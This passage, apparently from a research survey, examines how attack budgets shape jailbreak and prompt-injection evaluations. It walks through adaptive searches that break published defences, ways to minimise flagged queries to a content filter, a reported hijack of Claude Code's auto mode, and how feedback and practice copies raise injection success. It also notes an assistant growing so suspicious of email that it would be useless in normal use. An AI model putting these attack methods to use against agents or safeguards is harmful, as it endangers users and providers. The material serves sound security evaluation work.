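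A budget for a transfer attack should count both calls to the target and the attacker's own computation. In one test, suffixes that GCG found on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to the larger Qwen3-8B. Nearly all the computation for such an attack takes place on the surrogate model, where the target's provider can't see it, and the attacker may need only a few calls to the target. Adding the two amounts together would conceal the attack's main advantage, so it seems better to report them separately, as He and colleagues do with target and helper calls.

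Researchers also disagree about whether a model counts as robust if attacking it takes a lot of resources. Ehghaghi and colleagues think a defender should aim to increase the resources an attack needs until realistic attackers give up. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, worry that a weak defence can look strong when attacks on it need a lot of resources. They report the total FLOPs used for each attack and also limit how unnatural its text may look.

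The limit uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens and used the counts to estimate P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁), the probability of each token given the one before it. For a window of eight tokens, the perplexity is

[1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇)]^(1/7).

A perplexity of 100 means that each token is, on average, as surprising as a pick from 100 equally likely choices. A jailbreak must stay below a perplexity of 38,276 in its eight-token windows. This very loose limit was set so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, but it still stops most of the gibberish that suffix searches produce.

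The limit made only a modest difference once the attacks were adapted to it. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate was 28% without the limit and 24% with it. The strongest attack, a random search called PRS, fell from 89% to 82%. PAIR, which writes fluent text anyway, stayed at 13%. PRS also used computation most efficiently, so an attack that produces unnatural text was still the better choice under a limit that favours natural text.

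A language model could measure perplexity too, but then an attacker would have to run that model on every candidate. Boreiko and colleagues avoided this partly because the extra computation could hide weaknesses from testers, much as masked gradients did for image classifiers. That is a good reason to keep computation low in a research test. In a deployed system, the extra computation may provide some protection, but less once one attacker has found and shared a jailbreak that others can reuse.

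Agreeing on a unit would not by itself make results comparable. PAIR succeeded on 79.5% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B within 100 target calls in *Fair ASR*, but on only 4% in the test by Boreiko and colleagues. Among other differences, their test gave the model a safety-minded system prompt (standing instructions from the provider) and used a different helper model.

### Flagged queries

Some queries are much riskier for an attacker than others. Someone trying to get a prohibited image past a social network's filter can upload hundreds of holiday photographs without trouble, but a few images that the filter recognises as prohibited may cost them the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore write the cost of an attack as

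cost = c₀ · Q_total + c_flagged · Q_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of one that the filter catches.

Attacks designed to save queries had ignored the difference between flagged and unflagged queries. In tests on ImageNet, where the original class stood in for prohibited content, at least half of the queries in each label-only attack were flagged. HopSkipJump used 1,752 queries to reach a given distance from the original image, and 953 of them were flagged. For the Boundary Attack, 3,843 of 4,555 queries were flagged.

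The "eggs" in the title come from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. An attacker has a similar problem when looking for the boundary between an image the filter accepts and one it catches. Suppose the boundary could be in any of 1,000 positions. A binary search finds it in about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Moving one position at a time from the accepted side may take 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to take large steps until the first flag, then go back and take small steps. This needs about 63 queries, two of which are flagged.

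Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on a commercial detector of sexual content, using a label-only attack called RayS. To reach the same median distance, the original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The original is more efficient if all queries count equally, but the modified attack becomes more efficient once each flag adds the equivalent of about 0.92 queries to the total. The detector didn't penalise flagged queries. If it had followed Facebook's published rule of restricting an account for a day after seven violations, the original attack would have needed about 25 accounts and the modified one about 12.

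The same idea can make an attack impractical. A modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but increased unflagged queries from about 800 to 1.1 million. This is worthwhile only if a flagged query is at least about 3,300 times as harmful to the attacker as an unflagged one. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either version could be better for the attacker. They recommend that researchers report both counts so that readers can weigh them for their own system.

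*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these modified attacks for sending millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, since unflagged queries should count for something too. Ordinary attacks give the two kinds equal weight, and the modified ones give flagged queries infinitely more. The paper develops attacks for any ratio in between.

The distinction matters for jailbreaks as well, though *Fair ASR* counts a blocked request and a harmless answer as one call each. If a provider closes accounts after repeated flags, an attack that takes 50 innocent-looking queries may be safer for the attacker than one that takes five obviously malicious ones.

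### Money

A budget in money can combine several of these costs and is easy to compare with what an attacker might gain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would need to spend on a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. FAR.AI tested four models on requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit only for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a method it didn't try might be cheaper.

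Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found can give a misleading average, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the accompanying paper, explains. Suppose a tester spends $900 to find one method and another $100 to produce 99 minor variations of it. The average is $10 per jailbreak, but an attacker starting from nothing would have to spend about $900 to get the first. The paper therefore also estimates the cost of finding a single universal jailbreak.

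The price of an attack can change even if the model's defences stay the same. For example, the search that used Google's fine-tuning losses was cheap because fine-tuning was free at the time. A budget given in dollars should therefore include the date and a list of what the tester paid for.

### Expert hours

Companies and governments often report how long skilled people spent trying to break a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public bounty programme for filters Anthropic placed around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants looked for one method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The paper estimates their combined effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Researchers at Anthropic divided the usage logs into blocks of time and calibrated the result against hours participants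 reported in a survey. They warn that self-reports may have inflated the total.

A total like this doesn't measure how long one attacker would need. A hundred people who each spend 47 hours may all try the same early ideas, while one person who spends 4,700 hours would learn from each failure. The total also counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's.

For a later version of the filters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports the number of queries as well as participants' own estimates of their development time. It counts only queries from users for whom the classifier refused more than 5% of requests, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. This is sensible, but it would also exclude a careful attacker who triggered the classifier less than once in 20 queries.

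The UK AI Security Institute usually reports the time its own specialists needed to succeed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's red team (its test attackers), Davies compares two models released six months apart. The first took about ten minutes and the second over seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The team needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Citing OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6, the security company Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours.

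These times aren't directly comparable to the 4,720 hours, because they measure how long a small team took to succeed, while the 4,720 hours are the combined effort of many volunteers. The team times also depend heavily on the topic. Davies says one model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones.

The number of queries made in an hour can vary widely. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's team sent thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused to help, until it complied. Testers may also have access that a criminal would lack. For a test of its safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model without certain guardrails, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.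 OpenAI also switched off some enforcement measures during testing. Such access helps testers find more weaknesses in limited time, but it makes the time they take a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The ten-minute result came from a public attack that the team already knew, so it doesn't include the work of inventing that attack. The team's methods also improve from one test to the next. If two models tested a year apart each take six hours to break, the second may have faced a much better attacker and have much better safeguards.

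## What changes when the attacker may adapt to the defence?

Researchers often test their own defences with attacks that other people wrote for earlier systems. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

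The defences work in four ways.

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the model's instructions. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so that the model won't treat it as instructions, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt found by automated search.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
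- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that scan text for attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from planted text.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, each of which proposed a text, checked how well it worked and revised it. The first was GCG, which they ran only against RPO. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case, and training then made its more successful texts more likely. The third was an evolutionary search of up to 800 queries per scenario, in which one language model rewrote the best earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second scored the results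 from 1 to 10. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which defence, if any, was in place.

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers on every harmful request in the test and against RPO on 98% of them. The search raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign from a reported 2% to 96%. A fixed attack text that comes with the benchmark had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching in as few as 1% of scenarios, while the search succeeded in more than 95%.

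That 1% comes from one combination, Spotlighting on the specially trained MetaSecAlign model. The table gives results for two ordinary models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The median covers only the scenarios that the search broke.

| Defence | User tasks completed, Gemini | Fixed text, Gemini | Search, Gemini | Median queries to first success, Gemini | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
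| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed text never worked, even without a defence, so a test that used only this text would have given every defence a perfect score. GPT-5 Mini was also more resistant to the search. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would break it too, but they didn't try one.

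The search had up to 800 tries per scenario, so its lead over the fixed text comes from repetition as well as adaptation. Its feedback was also generous, since it received the filter's confidence score when attacking a filter. It got past PIGuard in 71% of scenarios on Gemini. Ma and colleagues' attacker, which received only a count of successes, had a 28.0% success rate against the same filter on GPT-4o-mini.

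The MELON results show more clearly how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without a description of MELON, and in 95% with the paper and implementation details. Most of the attack's success therefore didn't depend on knowing the design.

Human attackers did better still as a group. In the 29 scenarios that entrants and the search both faced, at least one of up to 500 entrants succeeded every time, while a single run of the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three entrants who tried all 29 scenarios, one beat the search, with 75%, and the other two did worse.

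Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection against such an agent will fail however often the attacker revises it, because the injected text can't change the plan. These defences suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read untrusted text before it can choose its next action.

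### Should a test limit the attacker's computation?

Nasr and colleagues object to testing defences with a low attack budget. They point out that a security proof in cryptography covers every attacker whose computation stays within stated bounds, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. They accept defences that work by increasing the computation an attack needs, provided the amount is beyond current technology. A low budget also makes a test hard to interpret, because when the attack fails, the defence may have worked or the attacker may have stopped too soon.

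The objection is that real attackers have limited budgets. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) say in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* that Nasr and colleagues used an unrealistic amount of computation. A defence that makes an attack take ten times the resources may also deter many people who would otherwise try it. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

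The complaint about computation doesn't fit the search very well. Half of its successes on an undefended Gemini came within 13 queries, and the highest median for any combination of model and defence was 110. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. The complaint fits the reinforcement learning attack better, since that attack used at least 160 queries per case and often relied on token probabilities, which many services withhold.

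The defences varied in how much they increased the number of queries an attacker needed. On Gemini, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised the median only from 13 to 14. PIGuard raised it to 46 and left 29% of scenarios unbroken, but it also cut the share of users' tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a drop few companies would accept.

MELON did much better in the part of the competition that used Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, where 11.1% of submissions succeeded without it and 0.4% with it. That difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who risks exposure with every try. But on GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the rate was 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Spotlighting seemed to raise the rate from 28.8% to 43.7%. These rates are noisy, partly because the prizes encouraged entrants who had already succeeded to keep submitting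 shorter versions.

The two sides are largely addressing different claims. One successful attack refutes the claim that a defence stops prompt injection. To check the claim that a defence makes attacks harder, the tester has to measure how often attacks succeed at several budgets, with and without the defence. Both tests need an attacker who adapts, because an attacker limited to a fixed text can't use a larger budget to get past the defence.

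### How the budget and the interface can change the verdict

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, measured a defence called antidistillation sampling at several budgets. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, sometimes without the permission of the teacher's owner. Antidistillation sampling alters the teacher's choice of words so that a student learns less from its answers. In the original evaluation, it reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% but also reduced the teacher's by 20%.

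The attacker in that evaluation asked each of 5,231 maths questions once and trained the student on all the responses. Libon and colleagues made this attacker stronger in three steps and tested it against five strengths of the defence.

1. The attacker deleted repetitive passages from the answers before training. This took no extra queries, and it raised the student's accuracy well above the original result.
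2. The attacker asked some questions again when the teacher got them wrong. With twice as many queries in total, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest strengths.
3. The attacker also chose the first word of every answer, which some services allow. One fixed word added about five percentage points at every budget. With the larger budgets, the defence had almost no effect at any of the five strengths.

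The loss to the student was about 40% or only a few percent, depending on the attacker. The interface matters because a provider can change it. DeepSeek lets customers write the start of an answer, while Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Libon and colleagues agree that budgets should be realistic. They suggest comparing the cost of an attack with the attacker's next-best option, such as training a similar model from scratch. They also propose a minimum. Because the defence makes the teacher's answers worse for everyone, honest customers will repeat some of their questions, and it makes no sense to assume that an attacker would send fewer queries than they do. With this budget, the attacker recovered nearly all of the student's accuracy even at the higher strengths. A realistic budget was therefore larger than the one in the original evaluation, and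 more damaging to the defence. (Florian Tramèr is an author of both this paper and the one by Nasr and colleagues, so the two positions are easier to reconcile than they may sound.)

### Fixed disguises and adaptive search

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) gives the full results of the AI4I study mentioned earlier. The study used 7,826 harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified it as harmful.

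| Attack | Feedback from the target | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play templates | None | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | None | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| TAP, the tree search | Replies, scored by another model | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The search results are lower than the 11.5% and 6.1% given earlier. Those figures come from the first version of the study, which used a more lenient panel of three judges.

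The first row counts attempts, six per request (one for each disguise). The third row counts requests, and a search of this size can send up to 36 prompts for each. The fairest comparison is the number of requests broken. On Opus 4.8, the disguises succeeded 80 times, so they broke at most 80 requests, while the search broke 667. On Fable 5, the disguises broke at most 17 and the search broke 393. The search therefore broke at least eight times as many requests on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many on Fable 5.

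Feedback explains only part of this. Roughly half of the search's successes on the two Fable models came at the first step, and in such a search the attacker writes its first prompts before seeing any reply. The attacker's advantage in those cases was that a language model had invented a new pretext for each request instead of reusing a fixed disguise. The results for Fable 5.1 also suggest a limited role for feedback, since a single persuasive rewording worked nearly as often as the full search. On Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the search did much better than one rewording, so the additional tries and the feedback probably mattered more there.

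Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under the search is also smaller than it looks. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attempts in the second and third rows, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the search attempts that did get an answer, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The study didn't include the filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would lower all of these rates.

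### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 prompt-injection scenarios run ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the same was true of two other Claude models.

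The attacks came from a search against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so this was a test of transfer attacks, with ten live attempts per scenario and no adaptation to auto mode. Even with auto mode switched off, the attacks succeeded against the newer models only 0.09% of the time on average. That is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if the average covers the same three models. The test could therefore show almost nothing about how much protection the classifier adds.

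Willison (2026) wrote at the time that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. On 26 August, 19 days after Anthropic's announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attack aimed at this particular system succeeded 60% to 80% of the time. The user in this test asked only for a summary of a web page, and the agent ran the attacker's code.

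*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that one version of the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and two others in three of five and four of five. The combined total is 10 successes in 15 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 88%. With so few runs, the true success rate is very uncertain, but the interval rules out anything close to zero for this attack. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

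Both results can be right, because they describe different attacks on the same product, but we can't attribute the whole difference to adaptation. Crosley notes that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the agent never read and obeyed an instruction from the attacker. The commissioned test may not have included any similar attack. The 60% to 80% is also the success rate of a finished attack and leaves out the work of developing it.

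According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and is a convenience feature, "not a security guarantee". Crosley thinks this is the honest position and that Anthropic should never have marketed the 0.00% as a property of the product. That seems right, because the figure depends as much on the 72 scenarios as on Claude Code.

Auto mode may still be a clear improvement on what it replaced. In another Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among the routine ones they were asked to approve. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Nobody had disguised these commands to get past the classifier, so the test provides little evidence of how auto mode would perform against a determined attacker. But it supports the view that a defence can be worth having even if somebody can break it.

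### Why there is no standard strong attack

Image researchers can run AutoAttack on a new defence and compare the result with those of many other defences. Limbach and colleagues say jailbreak testing has no equivalent and explain why one is hard to build. Attacks that use gradients need the model's weights, which the owners of the most capable models keep private, and these attacks are hard to use against a chain of separate filters. Some black-box attacks adapt well only because an expert rewrites them for each target. Others need a lot of computation, or depend on an attacker model that is hard to retrain for a new defence.

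Success is also harder to judge than it is for an image classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, because somebody has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Limbach and colleagues compared automated judges with people and found that the judges could overstate success rates by up to 213%, so a true rate of 10% might come out as 31%. An automated attacker can also learn to exploit its scoring rule. When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, the attacker was supposed to make the model output a chosen phrase, and it learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times in the input. This showed only that language models tend to copy repeated text.

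A defence that withstands even a good standard attack may still fail against a person with a new idea. Nasr and colleagues say that their automated attacks are less reliable than PGD is on images, and they warn developers against designing defences to beat those attacks. They recommend that researchers try to break their own defences by hand and publish them in a form that other people can easily attack.

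## What can the author of a prompt injection see?

The author of a prompt injection puts text in a web page, an email or a file, but doesn't decide when an agent reads it or what the agent is doing at the time. If they see no effect, they usually can't tell whether the agent never opened the text, ignored it, or tried to obey it and was blocked by a filter.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who is an ordinary participant in somebody else's business, such as a vendor, a buyer, or an outside contributor to a software project. The attacker can write only where that role normally writes, must do so before the agent starts work, and can't watch the agent's reasoning or intercept its tool calls. They know which kinds of decision their text might influence, but not the exact task. In one case, a buyer submits evidence in a dispute claiming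 a refund of $1,074.99, when the amount authorised in the platform's records is $899.99.

Such an attacker can't ensure that the agent ever faces the decision they want to influence, so the researchers paired each attack with a task that leads to it. Their success rates therefore measure only the last of three factors:

P(harm) = P(read) × P(relevant | read) × P(success | read and relevant).

The first factor is the chance that an agent reads the text, and the second is the chance that its task involves the targeted decision. Without a defence, the third factor averaged 17.0%. If agents read half of the planted texts, and a tenth of those runs involve the targeted decision, the overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 0.85%. An author who gets no feedback can't tell which of the three factors caused a failure.

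### How feedback returns

Some authors do learn what happened. Feedback can reach them in several ways:

- A reply. An agent that answers email or posts in a group chat may send its response straight to the author. Even a refusal shows that an agent read the message.
- A public comment or code change. If a bot maintains an open-source project, outside contributors can see what it writes and which changes it accepts.
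- A request to the author's server. If the text gets an agent to open an address the author controls, the server records the visit. The absence of a visit is much harder to interpret.
- Money. The buyer in the refund dispute sees how much the platform pays.
- Practice on the author's own copy of the product. This can show everything the agent does, including its tool calls and any warnings.

All of these except practice require an attempt on a real victim. A buyer who filed 200 false disputes to perfect the wording would attract attention long before the last, and probably couldn't get a private copy of the marketplace's agent to practise on. But anyone can run Claude Code on their own computer, so Rehberger could estimate how often his attack on auto mode worked without trying it on a victim. A copy may still differ from the victim's system in its instructions, connected tools or filters.

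### What four 2026 papers assume

Papers on agent security make very different assumptions about the author of a prompt injection. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) allows one live attempt and no feedback. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker see the agent's visible actions and revise the text. *AttriGuard* allows 200 evaluations with feedback from the defence. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) doesn't let the attacker revise anything, but it plants the texts in working email, chat and web services that the researchers control.

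| Paper | Attacker knows | Attacker sees | Tries | What this requires in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | The user's request, the agent's role, a description of the tool to misuse | Nothing from the live target | One per case, after practice | A predictable task and a similar agent to practise on |
| Chen and colleagues | Neither the user's request nor the agent's instructions | The agent's actions and what its tools return | Repeated, up to a limit | An agent that works in public, or a copy |
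| *AttriGuard* | The user's task, the agent and the defence | The agent's inputs and outputs, and what the defence blocked | 200 per case | An insider's view, or an exact copy and a good guess at the task |
| Zhao and colleagues | Which services the agent reads | Nothing that changes the attack | 169 fixed cases | Access to each service, such as membership of a group chat |

The single attempt in the first row comes after a lot of preparation. Hou and colleagues' attacker practises on 1,600 cases in one benchmark and 480 in another, with a full view of what the agent does. A language model derives general strategies from the successes and failures, and these guide the single text written for each new case. In the notation used earlier, *k* is 1 and *Q* is at least several hundred.

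This preparation made up for the missing feedback. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the attack succeeded in 80.3% of cases on the first benchmark, averaged over two simple defences. Two rival methods, which could query the target five times per case, succeeded in 65.0% and 58.5%. The first benchmark makes attacks look easier than they are, because it forces the tool the attacker wants into every stage of the agent's work. In the second benchmark, tools really run and the agent's instructions warn it about planted commands. The new attack succeeded in 82.5% of cases there, and the two rivals in 45.8% and 60.8%. All of these results come from single runs, and the second benchmark has only 60 test cases.

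Practising on an inaccurate copy also helped. On the second benchmark, strategies learned against one defence succeeded in 68.3% of cases against the other, compared with 83.3% for strategies learned against the defence being attacked.

Chen and colleagues show how much an attacker can gain from seeing the agent's actions. Their program sorts each failure by whether the agent did part of what the attacker wanted, noticed the attack, or ignored the text. A language model then uses this to revise the text. In 120 test cases aimed at direct harm, texts based on known disguises succeeded 24.2% of the time without revision and 66.7% with it, after an average of about 2.5 rounds. Part of the gain comes from having more tries, but a handful of informative responses clearly helped a lot, and someone emailing a stranger's agent would not normally see them. The program also fully succeeded on five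 of nine targets in Claude Code running a MiniMax model instead of Claude. Anyone can install Claude Code, so an attacker could realistically get this feedback there, at least for practice.

*AttriGuard* calls its own attacker unlikely in the real world and uses it as a stress test. It also defines a "realistic attacker", who knows neither the task nor the defence, sees nothing, and must write texts that work across many systems. The table compares standard attack texts with the 200-query search on 61 cases, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

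| Defence | Standard texts | Search, 200 queries | Search, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0.0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0.0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The extra 300 queries broke at most five more cases for any defence, so switching from a fixed text to an informed search mattered much more than the exact size of the budget. The column for standard texts can still understate the risk from a realistic attacker. Hou and colleagues' attacker also sees nothing from the live target, but gets far better results than standard texts do by practising elsewhere.

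Zhao and colleagues ran an agent on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants. They gave it test accounts for email and three chat services, and a real cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Between 10.7% and 29.6% of their 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. All 15 attacks through group chats worked on all five models. Of the other 154 attacks, about three (2%) succeeded on the most resistant model and about 35 (23%) on the most vulnerable.

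The group chats also give the attacker the best chance to learn, because a member can address the agent directly, choose when to do so, and usually read its answer. Such an attacker is closer to a jailbreaker than to someone who hides text in a document, so it makes little sense to assume the same feedback for all seven of the services tested.

### The hackmyclaw experiment

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public test in which attackers got almost no feedback. Irarrázaval set up Fiu, an OpenClaw assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and invited anyone to try to extract a file of secrets from it by email. Fiu's instructions included a few lines forbidding it to reveal the file or run commands because of an email. Fiu could send email, but Irarrázaval had told it not to reply because answering everyone would have been too expensive.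 An attacker therefore had to persuade Fiu both to disclose the secrets and to send a message.

More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secrets never leaked. Some attempts were sophisticated, with invented emergencies, false claims of authority and several languages. The absence of leaks is good evidence that no participant sent a text that worked reliably on this model at the first attempt. Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier.

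The 6,000 emails were not independent attempts, so the rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit of 0.05% on their average success rate. Fiu at first processed emails in batches, and a few obvious attacks at the start of a batch made it more likely to treat the later emails as attacks. Irarrázaval later had it read each email in a fresh context. Even if every attempt had been independent, the limit would apply only to the average across the emails people chose to send, and a skilled attacker's best text could succeed much more often.

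After about 500 emails, Fiu also noted in its memory that the volume pointed to "a coordinated security exercise". When somebody congratulated it on its fame, it replied that this might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An assistant in normal use receives an occasional malicious email among many that its owner wants it to act on. Extreme suspicion would make such an assistant useless, but it carried no penalty in this contest, which measured only whether the secrets leaked.

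A participant who got no answer also couldn't tell whether Fiu had recognized the attack immediately or had nearly sent the file. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes but had no feedback from one attempt to improve the next. Irarrázaval, who would have let Fiu reply to everyone given unlimited credits, thinks an exchange of 20 emails would be more dangerous than 20 one-shot attempts. Chen and colleagues' results support this, since two or three informed revisions nearly tripled their success rate.

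*LivePI* also tested Opus 4.6, as one of five models, on the same assistant software. At least 10.7% of the attacks succeeded against each model, so the clean record in Irarrázaval's test doesn't apply to other ways of reaching the agent. It may still be representative of email from strangers, because most of the successful *LivePI* attacks on the most resistant model came through group chats.

### One message to 1,000 inboxes

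Thousands of emails to a single inbox are conspicuous, and Google suspended Fiu's account for three days because of them. A criminal would more plausibly send one email to each of thousands of inboxes. Suppose a message has a 0.1% chance of compromising any one inbox's agent. Sent to 1,000 inboxes, it would compromise an average of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 agent. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

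They are unlikely to be independent, because every inbox receives the same text and many of the agents share a model, a filter, or the software that prepares an email for the model. Let R be the share of inboxes on which a particular text works. R differs from text to text, and the attacker doesn't know it in advance. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 inboxes is the average of

1 − (1 − R)^1000

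over the possible values of R. The next table shows three cases in which the average of R is 0.1%.

| How the 0.1% arises | Chance of at least one success | Average number compromised when there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Every text works on 0.1% of inboxes | 63% | 1.6 |
| One text in ten works on 1% of inboxes, the rest on none | 10% | 10 |
| One text in 1,000 works on every inbox, the rest on none | 0.1% | 1,000 |

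In every row, the expected number of victims is one, and the owner of a single inbox faces the same risk. But a provider whose agent reads mail for a million customers should worry most about the last row, because one successful text compromises all of them, and attackers will collectively send many texts.

Tests on web pages provide some evidence that shared software affects whether injections succeed. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) took 100 different injections from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received a page as plain text, 1.1% when they received its HTML code, and 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. The lowest rate is partly due to models failing on very long inputs. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows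 a passage was hidden from human readers. A product's choice of format affects all its users at once, so injection success rates across those users rise and fall together.

As the broadcast example also shows, an attacker without feedback can still have many live attempts, because the number of attempts depends on how many agents read the text, whether or not they answer. In the notation used earlier, *k* is 1,000, *F* is nothing, and *A* is "no", because the attacker writes every message before seeing any result. With a web page, each visit by an agent is another attempt for as long as the page stays up, at almost no extra effort or expense to the author.

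Varying the text reduces the correlation and requires no feedback either. In the second row of the table, an attacker who sends ten unrelated texts, each to 100 inboxes, has a 48% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% for a single text. But the texts would have to differ in method as well as wording, and the duplicates in *PIPETTE* showed that automated attackers often don't manage this.

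A test with one attempt per case, like Hou and colleagues', therefore measures the risk to one victim. To estimate what a campaign could achieve, a tester would also need to know how many agents will read the text and how correlated their failures are.

### Injections in the wild

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers for known injection phrases. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. 54 templates account for 95% of them, so most agents that encounter an injection are reading text that many others have already read. About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata.

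The table lists some of the purposes the study found. We can infer the last column from the purpose, but the study didn't examine what the injections' authors saw.

| Purpose | Injections | What the author could observe |
|---|---|---|
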